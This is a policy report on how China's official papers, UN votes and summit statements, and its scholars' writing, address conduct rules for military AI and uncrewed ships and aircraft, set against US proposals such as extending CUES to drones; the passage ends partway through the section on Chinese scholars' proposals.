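# Chinese official and scholarly positions on conduct rules for military AI and uncrewed systems

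## Existing rules for US–China military encounters and the gap for uncrewed craft

China and the United States are both adding large numbers of uncrewed ships, submarines, aircraft and vehicles to their forces, steered remotely or by their own software. Governments discuss rules for these systems in two settings. At the United Nations in Geneva, they debate autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Between themselves, China and the United States have a handful of agreements on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification, exchange of information or a code of conduct that lower the risk of war by mistake.

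Several bodies speak for China on these questions, with unequal authority. The foreign ministry states the government's position, including at the UN. The defence ministry speaks for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and signs agreements with foreign militaries, but the Communist Party's Central Military Commission commands the troops. Researchers at PLA institutes and scholars at universities publish under their own names. Officials listen to some of them, but they cannot commit the state.

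The two countries have already had one dispute over an uncrewed craft. On 15 December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took a US underwater drone from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. The drone was an ocean glider, a slow torpedo-shaped instrument that measures water conditions. The US survey ship USNS Bowditch was about to recover it and radioed to ask for it back, but the Chinese ship left with it. The Pentagon called the seizure unlawful, described the glider as a vessel with sovereign immunity and demanded its return. China's defence ministry replied that its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to keep it from endangering shipping, and it complained about US reconnaissance near China's coast. China returned the glider on 20 December, close to where it had taken it.

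Both navies had by then adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a voluntary 2014 agreement, but it did not help. The code does not cover underwater drones, according to Huang in *China and US ‘need rules’ for underwater drone clashes*. Yan Yan, a maritime lawyer at a Chinese government think tank, told Huang that the drones were in a legal grey area and that an appendix to the code could cover them.

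The gap comes from the definitions in CUES, which governs encounters between the naval ships and naval aircraft of different states. The English text, printed beside a Japanese translation in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), counts unmanned aerial vehicles as naval aircraft, but its list of naval ships includes only warships, auxiliaries and submarines. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, which rules out a glider. An uncrewed vessel might still count as an auxiliary, which the code defines as a vessel the armed forces own or exclusively control, with no mention of a crew. Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine officer at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, nevertheless reads the code as excluding uncrewed vessels in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024).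 He has done the closest clause-by-clause work on the problem.

In Tsinghua CISS's *China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2023), Hu Bo, who directs a maritime strategy centre at Peking University, puts encounters between the Chinese and US militaries at more than ten a day and thousands a year. Hu counts all air and sea encounters in the waters around China and does not specify how close two units must come, so most are presumably routine. The Pentagon's count is much narrower, and in October 2023 it reported more than 180 Chinese intercepts of US aircraft over two years that it considered coercive or risky. Neither figure separates out encounters with uncrewed craft.

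### What the agreements require of a commander

Most of these arrangements are modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It regulated dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks, and the two navies soon added signals for showing intent. Delegations met every year to review what had gone wrong. David Winkler, a naval historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in December 2023, attributes much of the agreement's success to the privacy of those reviews. Each navy documented the other's infractions quietly, and at one meeting a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the agreement and promised to punish him.

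China and the United States took longer to reach a similar agreement, partly because neither liked the comparison with the Cold War. When their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, the US delegation kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because of its Cold War connotations. China long opposed an encounters agreement because it felt one would imply a Soviet-style adversarial relationship, according to a press report that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command carried in 2014. Some in the US Navy also thought nothing new was needed. Pedrozo (2012), in *U.S.-China Incidents at Sea*, quotes a Chief of Naval Operations who, when asked about an incidents agreement with China, said the international collision regulations already served as one.

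The 1998 agreement mainly set up a yearly closed-door consultation. It included no signals, so a captain facing a Chinese ship had no new way to show intent. CUES supplied those signals. New Zealand first proposed such a code in 1994 (Zhou 2014, *Avoiding Incidents at Sea*), and the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regional gathering of navies, adopted the current version at Qingdao in April 2014.

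Under CUES, a commander should keep a safe distance from foreign ships, but the code does not specify that distance. It lists factors to weigh, including visibility, traffic, propulsion reliability, crew training and an understanding of the other vessel's intentions. A prudent commander also avoids aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar at the other side, shining lights at its bridge or cockpit, using lasers that could hurt people or damage equipment, and flying aerobatics nearby. Ships call each other in English on VHF channel 16 and identify themselves by name or call sign and nationality. The commander decides whether to exchange positions and intentions as well.

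In November 2014, the two defence ministers signed a memorandum that put much of this into a bilateral text. The preamble to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) links it to CUES, the 1998 agreement and the 1972 collision regulations. The collision regulations are binding treaty law and apply to every vessel under either flag. Under the memorandum, military vessels that meet at sea are to keep a safe distance, commanders are to avoid simulated attacks, and neither side is to board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without explicit consent. A further annex, added in September 2015, covers encounters in the air. The whole memorandum, including this annex, is non-binding. The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) highlights its escape clause, under which the parties follow the rules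 "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements."

Many of these rules assume that both craft have crews. An uncrewed boat may have no equipment for answering a voice call on the usual frequencies, and it has no bridge crew to dazzle or whose training a foreign captain could estimate. The 2015 annex also tells aircrew to refrain from uncivil language and unfriendly gestures. The collision regulations require a proper look-out by sight and hearing, and it is open to interpretation whether cameras and microphones satisfy this. The memorandum's definition of a military vessel is a more serious difficulty because it determines whether the other clauses apply at all. The definition refers to both the law of the sea convention and CUES, and Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, an account by a funder of the CNAS work, notes that these cross-references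 seem to exclude uncrewed systems. The ban on salvage without consent therefore probably did not apply to the glider in 2016.

The rules cover uncrewed aircraft somewhat better, since CUES names them, but are still ambiguous about how a drone should avoid a collision. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on a US MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart argues that these manoeuvres would have violated the 1972 agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. But in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the longer report behind that article, he concedes that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented the incident, because nothing stops a state that wants to break them.

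The record with crewed ships supports this. The 1972 agreement reduced collisions and near-collisions but did not end them, and Soviet warships were still shouldering US ships in the 1980s. Despite the memorandum, Chinese warships have made close approaches to US ships that the collision regulations forbid. Winkler gives several reasons why the Chinese agreements have held up less well. The two governments disagree about what a foreign navy may do in a coastal state's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea out to 200 nautical miles. Each side now tends to learn of its own units' alleged misbehaviour from social media, and a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit to bad piloting after such publicity. Some of the misbehaviour may also be policy. Winkler cites Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead US forces in the Indo-Pacific, who believed that Chinese forces had orders to be more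 aggressive. Finally, the 1972 agreement bound the two governments, whereas the Chinese agreements are between defence ministries, and the leadership in Beijing has set these agreements aside when it wanted to suspend military contacts.

CUES and the memorandum also have a gap unrelated to uncrewed craft, as they do not expressly cover coast guards or China's maritime militia. Williams (2021), in *What's Next for U.S.-China Military Relations?*, cites a count of 70 major incidents in the South China Sea since 2010, 73 percent of which involved Chinese law-enforcement vessels. Williams wanted this gap closed first, as a small step towards harder subjects such as military robotics. More modestly, the International Crisis Group (2022) suggested that in some cases the best option might be to make better use of existing hotlines and maritime rules.

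### The US proposals

The idea of a separate agreement for autonomous craft comes from CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), in which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested it for further study. Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would borrow from the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement and from prize law, the old rules on how warships and privateers could stop and seize ships while months away from their own superiors. An autonomous vessel is in a comparable position if its communications fail. The agreement would set out how such craft behave around foreign forces, have governments share information about deployments in disputed areas, and give the militaries a channel for questions, possibly a hotline for incidents under way. Horowitz and Scharre stress that this approach has a practical advantage over arms control, because a foreign navy can observe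 a drone's behavior but cannot inspect its code.

They add several measures that a state could take with or without such an agreement:

- A declaration that its autonomous craft will not fire first but will return fire. If every navy adopted this "shoot-second" posture, the result could be stable.
- Markings, lights or radio broadcasts that show how autonomous a craft is.
- Areas closed to autonomous systems, for instance where territorial claims overlap.
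- Human control over every nuclear launch decision, and no nuclear weapons on uncrewed launch platforms.

They acknowledge the weak points. A marking helps only if the state has reason to use it truthfully, and "levels of autonomy" are unclear even to the people who operate the machines. Closed areas are difficult because the riskiest waters are the ones whose status the parties dispute. As a historical warning, they cite First World War submarines, which could not follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so the rules broke down.

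Shugart's 2024 proposals are narrower and closer to treaty drafting. They cover all uncrewed craft, including remote-controlled ones, because the difference between remote control and autonomy is a matter of software that outsiders cannot verify. In the first of three steps, the United States, preferably with allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines, would declare that it applies CUES and the 2014 and 2015 texts to its own uncrewed vessels and aircraft. It would then negotiate small amendments with China so that those texts plainly cover both sides' uncrewed craft. The last step would be a fuller agreement that sets working radio frequencies for reaching uncrewed craft, bans nuclear weapons aboard them, and requires both sides to fly drones in ways that minimise hazards to other aircraft. Both sides would also promise not to blind the craft's navigation sensors or disrupt their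 control links, and would agree on a way to announce that a craft is no longer under effective control. In a time of tension, the two militaries could also announce areas where their uncrewed craft would operate only unarmed. This is easier to accept than the permanent closed areas proposed in 2021, since neither side has to set boundaries in advance.

Shugart judges measures by whether the other side can check compliance. Outsiders can check a craft's position, speed, lights, broadcasts and everyday behaviour, as well as some visible weapons. They cannot check whether it is under remote control or steering itself, which is a reason against the autonomy markings suggested three years earlier. The nuclear ban seems inconsistent with this test, because the 2024 CNAS report recommends it while listing nuclear weapons aboard an uncrewed craft among the things that outsiders cannot readily verify.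 The ban is also the only measure that neither side could suspend. Either government could exempt its uncrewed systems from the rest at any time and for as long as it liked. That clause presumably makes the rules easier to sign, but it also allows them to lapse when tension rises.

CNAS tested the ideas in a tabletop exercise with the Hoover Institution, whose wargaming specialist Jacquelyn Schneider ran it. Founders Pledge, which gave $100,000 for the wider project and arranged for a second donor to match it, describes a scenario set in 2030, in which China is holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands. The United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides have large numbers of autonomous systems in the air and at sea. Groups of participants played out the crisis under different assumptions about which confidence-building measures were already in place.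 The participants included current and former US policymakers, military officers, academics and people from AI companies. Founders Pledge lists no Chinese delegation.

The participants concluded that the United States and its allies would gain from adopting the rules even if China refused them, or accepted and then flouted them. Shugart gave three reasons in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. The United States would probably program its craft to behave this way in any case, so it would concede little by adopting the rules. A public declaration sets the terms of debate and puts pressure on Beijing. And predictable drones on one side reduce accidents even if the other side's drones are reckless. The first reason slightly weakens the third, because if the craft would behave well anyway, most of the safety benefit would arrive without a declaration. The declaration would add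 to that benefit by letting others know what to expect. The participants also found that the measures may do little in a full-blown crisis, when either side might set them aside and use drones precisely because losing one kills no one. The exercise is weak evidence about China because it recorded how mostly American experts expected a crisis to go, but its case for adopting the rules unilaterally does not depend on how China responds.

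### An uncrewed vessel closes on a Chinese warship

Suppose a US uncrewed surface vessel is patrolling the South China Sea under the control of its own software, while an operator ashore monitors it by satellite. A Chinese destroyer appears off the vessel's starboard bow on a crossing course.

Under the collision regulations, a power-driven vessel gives way to another on its starboard side, so the drone should turn early and clearly while the destroyer holds its course and speed. If the drone does not turn, the destroyer's officers would follow CUES and call it in English on channel 16 as "unknown station", perhaps without getting an answer. They must then take whatever action will avoid a collision, and choose a safe distance without knowing what the other vessel intends. If the captain decides to dazzle the drone's cameras or jam its link, the memorandum has no clause against doing that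 to an uncrewed vessel. CUES treats interference with command and control systems as a possible safety hazard, but its remedy is to tell the source and ask it to stop. If the destroyer's crew hoists the drone out of the water, the two governments would again be arguing, as they did in December 2016, about whether the drone was a vessel.

A unilateral US declaration would change only the American side's obligations. The captain would know which rules the drone was supposed to follow but would owe it nothing new. Shugart's small amendments would make the drone a military vessel under the memorandum, so the safe-distance rule and the ban on salvage without consent would apply to both sides. Under the fuller agreement, the destroyer would have a frequency for reaching the operator and would be committed not to blind or jam the drone. If the satellite link had failed and the software was misbehaving,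 the drone or its operator could announce it, as a ship with a broken rudder does today by hoisting two black balls.

The destroyer's captain would still be unable to tell whether a person or a program was steering the drone, or what it would do if fired upon, since a declaration that it will only shoot second is just a promise. Clearer rules could also make one kind of encounter worse. CNAS warns that a breach can serve to justify escalation in a crisis. If a drone is known to follow the rules but approaches anyway and reports no fault, the captain will see a deliberate provocation.

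## What China's official papers, votes and summit statements commit it to

China's official papers on military AI deal with weapons and how states should govern them, and barely cover encounters between craft at sea. The fullest is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. China submitted it in December 2021 to a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

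The paper has eight headings. Under each, China sets out what "countries" should do, and it rarely speaks of itself alone.

| Heading | What China asks of states | What weight the request has |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic security | Develop military AI prudently, do not seek "absolute military advantage", prevent miscalculation and escalation | Exhortation |
| Military policies | Never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony | Partly repeats the UN Charter's limits on force; the rest is exhortation |
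| Law and ethics | Make new weapons comply with international humanitarian law, reduce collateral harm, observe national or regional ethical norms | Humanitarian law already binds China; each state or region sets its own ethical norms |
| Technological security | Keep weapons under human control, try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, protect data and restrict its military use | The most specific request, with no treaty behind it |
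| Research and development | Show self-restraint, keep people involved throughout a weapon's life, hold humans responsible, train operators | Each state would judge its own compliance |
| Risk management | Regulate by tiers and categories, avoid premature use, limit proliferation | Each state would set its own tiers |
| Rule-making | Hold dialogues and work towards a universal regime based on broad consensus | No forum, text or date |
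| International cooperation | Help developing countries, do not draw ideological lines or overstretch "national security" | Aimed mainly at richer states |

A position paper is not legally binding, even on the government that issued it. China must already obey humanitarian law and, as a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, review the legality of new weapons. The paper's most substantive request beyond existing law is for human control. It says weapons "must" be under human control, but asks states only to make efforts to ensure they can be suspended. A treaty requiring human control could rule out some weapons, depending on what "control" meant. Most of the other requests are loose enough for a government to say that it already meets them.

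Part of the paper also criticizes the United States. Li Song, the ambassador who presented it, told the conference that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. Chinese officials regularly accuse Washington of seeking such superiority.

The paper contains nothing on encounters between ships or aircraft, advance notification or hotlines. China asks states to prevent "strategic miscalculation" but proposes no confidence-building measure for doing so.

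### Which autonomous weapons China would ban

China was more precise the following year. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to the CCW's expert group, it divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. Lethality: it carries enough of a lethal payload, and the means to use it.
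2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions beyond what humans expect.

China suggests a legal ban on weapons that have all five characteristics it considers to define an unacceptable weapon, modelled on the CCW's protocol against blinding lasers. Under its definition, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but always stays under human control. People can suspend it at any time, and it can be used in line with the humanitarian-law principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

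A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. One such weapon might search for a certain type of air-defence radar and choose among the radars it finds without asking anyone, while its operator can still call it back. This weapon is lethal. It is probably not autonomous in China's sense, because the power to recall it is a form of control, though one could argue otherwise if the operator never uses that power. It clearly does not meet the other three tests, because the operator can end the mission, the software looks for one kind of target, and it does not rewrite itself in flight. China would not ban this weapon, and would presumably class it as acceptable if it can tell radars from civilian equipment and its operators take the usual care to protect bystanders.

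If the enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer recall the munition or intervene, so the munition meets the first three criteria. The ban still does not cover it, because it is neither indiscriminate nor self-modifying. But it no longer fits the description of an acceptable weapon either, since nobody can suspend it. China's paper has no third class for such a case, even though armies jam drones every day.

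Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, calls the line China has drawn "remarkably narrow" in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He argues that the cumulative test does not cover a wide range of weapons, many of which China is developing, including some that could not reliably tell civilians from combatants. The fourth and fifth criteria support his argument. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a weapon that could only kill indiscriminately would be unlawful even without a new protocol. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that develops abilities they did not expect. Weapons that meet all the criteria could exist, but it is hard to name one that any armed force would want.

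China introduces its criteria as "including but not limited to" the five, and it invites more specific standards for autonomy and evolution. Further standards could widen the class of weapons covered if they lowered the threshold for what counts as autonomous, or narrow it if they became a sixth condition. Mako finds that China's contributions up to the end of the 2025 sessions still require a weapon to meet all the criteria.

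China gives several reasons for drawing the line where it does. It says the technology has civilian as well as military uses, so a broad discussion would raise more disagreements and might produce nothing. It also says that the CCW was not meant to prohibit all conventional weapons, and that autonomy can reduce casualties among soldiers and help a weapon survive on the battlefield. Its main argument is that a weapon can be autonomous at one link of the "killing chain", the sequence from observing a target to acting against it, without having indiscriminate effects, so a general ban could weaken legitimate defence. This is a good argument against banning autonomy as such but a weaker defence of the five-part test, since a state could permit autonomous navigation and still prohibit weapons that choose human targets with nobody able to intervene.

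China would exclude drones that only gather intelligence from a ban, because in its view they raise no humanitarian concerns, however autonomous they are. This exclusion matters a great deal at sea, since a ban on China's terms would not cover the US glider of 2016 or any unarmed patrol boat. China also resisted widening the talks. Most states in the expert group wanted to drop the word "lethal" from the description of the weapons under discussion, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. A successful negotiation in Geneva could therefore leave the gap in the encounter rules unchanged.

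For the acceptable class, China leaves each country to decide its own measures based on its "national situation". It also supports exchanges between states on reducing risk, through case studies and scenario workshops. This is the most practical offer in any of the papers, and the closest to the tabletop exercises that American think tanks run.

### What China has added since 2023

In October 2023, Xi Jinping's government issued a general programme for AI, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Its one sentence on military use asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in researching, developing and applying military AI. The sentence comes at the end of a paragraph about developing AI for good and keeping it from terrorists and criminal groups. Most of the rest of the document concerns civilian matters: equal rights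 to develop AI, open-source access, privacy, bias, testing by level of risk, and opposition to "exclusive groups" and supply-chain barriers.

Mako describes the initiative as stressing human oversight in military applications. This somewhat overstates the text, because the clause about keeping AI under human control is in a separate paragraph addressed to research and development organisations. The defence ministry itself linked human control to military use a month later. Jiang (2023), in *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI*, reported that ministry spokesman Wu Qian repeated the "prudent and responsible" formula and called for "absolute human control" over the weapons concerned. The military's public position thus matches the diplomats', though a press conference answer does not have the force of an order to the troops.

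The foreign ministry's longest recent text, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), answers a General Assembly request for states' views on military AI. The ministry lists five principles: prudence, a "people-centered approach", AI for good, agile governance and multilateralism. It proposes clear guidelines, better governance measures (chiefly testing systems according to their risk) and more cooperation. Much of this repeats what China said in 2021. The ministry adds a call to avoid "misunderstandings and miscalculations", but proposes no hotline, notification or rule for encounters to go with it. It also extends risk-based testing to military AI for the first time in these papers, but drops the earlier request that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

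China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, is mostly about mine clearance and the convention in general. On autonomous weapons, China calls the CCW the "most appropriate forum" and supports the expert group's work under its existing mandate, hoping for substantive progress "as soon as possible". The paper does not propose a treaty on these weapons. China notes that it has joined the convention and all five of its protocols. This record of accepting binding rules in the forum is a reason to take its participation seriously, and would be relevant if the parties adopted a sixth protocol.

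Chinese officials took the same position in 2026. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control "at all times", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). In October the foreign ministry's arms control chief, Sun Xiaobo, named four principles: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. In the same speech he accused the United States of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority", according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

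China is less clear about how much control it has in mind. Its 2022 description of acceptable weapons comes closest to a definition, and Mako reads it as allowing a person to supervise a weapon and step in when necessary, without approving each strike. On that reading, an uncrewed vessel could pick its own targets and still be under "human control", as long as someone ashore was supervising it and could intervene.

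A 2025 Chinese statement on nuclear weapons bears more directly on the American proposals for conduct rules. In it, China argues that preventing crises should come before managing them, and condemns the hypocrisy of stirring up confrontation while calling for "guardrails". The statement concerns nuclear risk, so it is not a formal rejection of maritime rules. But China could easily make the same objection to a US proposal for safer encounters near its coast, since that proposal also assumes that the encounters will continue.

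### Votes and declarations

China has acted more cautiously than its support for international rules might suggest. On 6 November 2025 it abstained when the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. Mako counts 156 states in favour. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution.

A few weeks earlier, China had told the same committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states had agreed on how to define the weapons and how far the rules should reach. The abstention fits that position, and China gave up nothing by abstaining. In a body that works by consensus, a government that insists on a narrow definition can help to delay that agreement. The SIPRI researchers list 42 CCW parties, not including China, that declared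 themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025.

Outside the UN, China has been more willing to endorse general appeals than detailed texts. In February 2023, it joined the United States and dozens of other governments in endorsing the call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague. It was not among the first endorsers of the US-led Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy that November. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a "blueprint for action", but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. All of these texts are non-binding, so endorsing them creates no legal obligation.

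The United States and China both declined to join the declaration at the third summit in February 2026, according to the headline of Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China's refusal is less telling in this case, because joining would have meant accepting restraints that its main rival had not.

### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's expert group worked for three years, including 30 days of formal meetings, on a set of elements for a possible instrument, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua relaying a Washington Post investigation, lists three of the deletions: a requirement that systems work predictably and reliably, consideration of ethics, and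 human review of targets that an AI system has identified. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting. By then 70 of the convention's parties, a majority, supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

China made a short statement at a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' transcript for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" on emerging technologies within the convention, and expected the review conference to agree by consensus on a "mutually acceptable mandate". Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more deliberation would settle nothing. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion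 and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China's wording was much less definite than either of these. It did not mention a protocol and was compatible with both courses.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and on Friday the draft mandate was for a "framework protocol". At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to prohibitions and restrictions, and both phrases were removed. The adopted mandate is to "elaborate,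 by consensus, an instrument", and the instrument's legal status is unsettled. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blames opposition from the United States and Russia for the weak result.

Press accounts describe China as open to a protocol. The Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), lists China and Iran with European and NATO states that "expressed support or willingness" for one. This category is loose, because the same report lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted being bound by new law, so a government could evidently belong to both groups. The report does not quote China, whose own statement in September went no further than rules and a mandate acceptable to all.

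The description is still plausible. China had proposed a legal ban in 2022, and a protocol built on its five criteria would constrain it very little. Løvold does not name China among the states that weakened the mandate, though much of the bargaining was private. Because Russia objected, China also never had to show which prohibitions it would accept. Its openness to a protocol is some evidence that it does not object to binding law in principle, but little evidence of whether it would give up a weapon it wants.

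### Human control in the leaders' statements

China made its most specific commitment on AI in Lima in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is political and has no means of verification, but both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily disown it.

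Two months before the Lima statement, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which also called for human control in nuclear matters. China may have preferred to deal with Washington directly, or objected to other parts of the document. The blueprint is also broader, covering human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons employment, while the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep the Lima promise while relying heavily on AI for early warning or for preparing its leaders' options.

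The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader in subject and much less exact. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, covers a television interview that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave after the trip. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said the agreement was that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. American diplomats in Geneva that week were more reserved. According to the Guardian, the United States said that the two presidents had discussed human control over autonomous weapons.

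Bessent's account cannot establish what Xi agreed to. Chinese officials had been calling for human control of weapons since 2021, so Beijing could easily accept some version of the understanding. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since a commander who orders an operation and leaves the rest to software has been involved in it. If the promise covers only major operations, it would not apply to an uncrewed boat on a routine patrol, even though the boat's software could steer it towards a Chinese destroyer without anyone having decided on a military operation.

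## What Chinese scholars propose and how they judge US proposals

Chinese scholars have written more than their government about the risks of military AI, and a few have suggested rules for uncrewed craft. Most of this writing concerns how a war might start or spread. Very little of it responds directly to the American proposals for encounters at sea.

### What defence researchers write for each other

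In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined what Chinese specialists publish in their own journals. He searched the main Chinese academic database by keyword for articles from 2020 to 2022, used titles and abstracts to pick out 130 relevant to military AI, and read them all. He then focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or fielding military AI systems. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of these, engineers and researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. Over three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

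Bresnick chose these articles because they discuss obstacles, so they can't show how common such worries are. The writers doubt that anyone can explain or predict what current AI systems will do, or that the systems can tell combatants from civilians. They fear that an enemy could deceive the software or corrupt its training data. Most of those Bresnick cites think the new technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms racing and make escalation harder to control. They repeatedly call AI a "double-edged sword", but still want the PLA to have these technologies.

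Most also believe that the United States is ahead. Researchers at a Tsinghua University laboratory described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks is probably an overstatement. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military keeps some of its data on paper. Others pointed out that China has not fought a war for over four decades, so it has little combat data to train on, and that exercises are a poor substitute. Scholars also complained that sensors have trouble distinguishing military from civilian ships in crowded waters and that underwater sensors are not good enough. These sensor problems matter for conduct rules because a drone that mistakes a warship for a freighter will not apply the naval code.

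Three months later, *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick 2024) reviewed more than 50 articles for their views on escalation. These articles probably overlap a good deal with the earlier set, so the findings do not independently confirm the earlier ones. Most of the writers again worked for the PLA or the defence industry. In almost every article that dealt with escalation, the writers argued that AI would make it harder to control. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expected crises to become more uncertain, and others warned that autonomous systems could push the two sides towards "infinite escalation".

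These warnings conflict with older Chinese military thinking, which holds that China can control a crisis and benefit from it. PLA guidance from 2013 describes measured escalation as useful for political ends. If the newer writers are right, a commander who orders a dangerous intercept to pressure Washington can be less sure of stopping any escalation that follows, and China has more reason to want rules. But Bresnick found no indication that Beijing would soon change its approach, and he does not regard any of the articles as authoritative PLA guidance.

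Scholars in China publish only permitted opinions. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so when an author recommended developing some technology, Bresnick took it as a hint that the PLA lacked it. Self-censorship and the removal of articles may also have skewed his sample, and even PLA authors may not know about the newest systems. But they write for Chinese colleagues, so they have little reason to posture for diplomatic effect. An earlier CSET study examined 58 such articles from 2016 to 2020, partly because critics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". The articles are good evidence that PLA researchers are allowed to say in print that AI makes crises harder to control, but readers can infer little from them about what the Central Military Commission will order, since their authors seldom set policy.

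*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026), a survey published in May by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, concentrates on nuclear weapons. Yuan finds that Chinese analysts still have little trust in AI and insist on human intervention in nuclear command. One of them, Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, set out in April 2025 how AI in nuclear command systems could raise the risk of escalation, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Yuan also reports that Chinese analysts are generally confident that nuclear deterrence will hold, and that they expect AI to affect conventional weapons more than nuclear ones.

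Yuan judges that the PLA is still behind the United States but is rapidly narrowing the gap. He relies mainly on research published outside China, so his judgement does not show that Chinese specialists feel less far behind than they did in 2022. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (RAND Corporation, March 2026), Wang, Lathrop and colleagues found that many PLA decision-makers were starting to recognise that integrating AI might create weaknesses an adversary could exploit.

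### Measures that Chinese scholars propose

Chinese state media covered confidence-building measures for military AI early, but the ideas they reported were American. The "scholars" in the headline of CGTN's *'Confidence-building measures' needed for military application of AI*, from January 2022, are Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The only Chinese voice in the article is Li Song, the disarmament ambassador, who was promoting China's position paper. CGTN evidently saw no conflict between that paper and the American proposal.

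Most proposals from Chinese scholars come from unofficial talks. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, with 14 rounds by June 2026. CISS names the foreign ministry among the ministries that commission its research, so its ideas can reach diplomats, but it names no military client.

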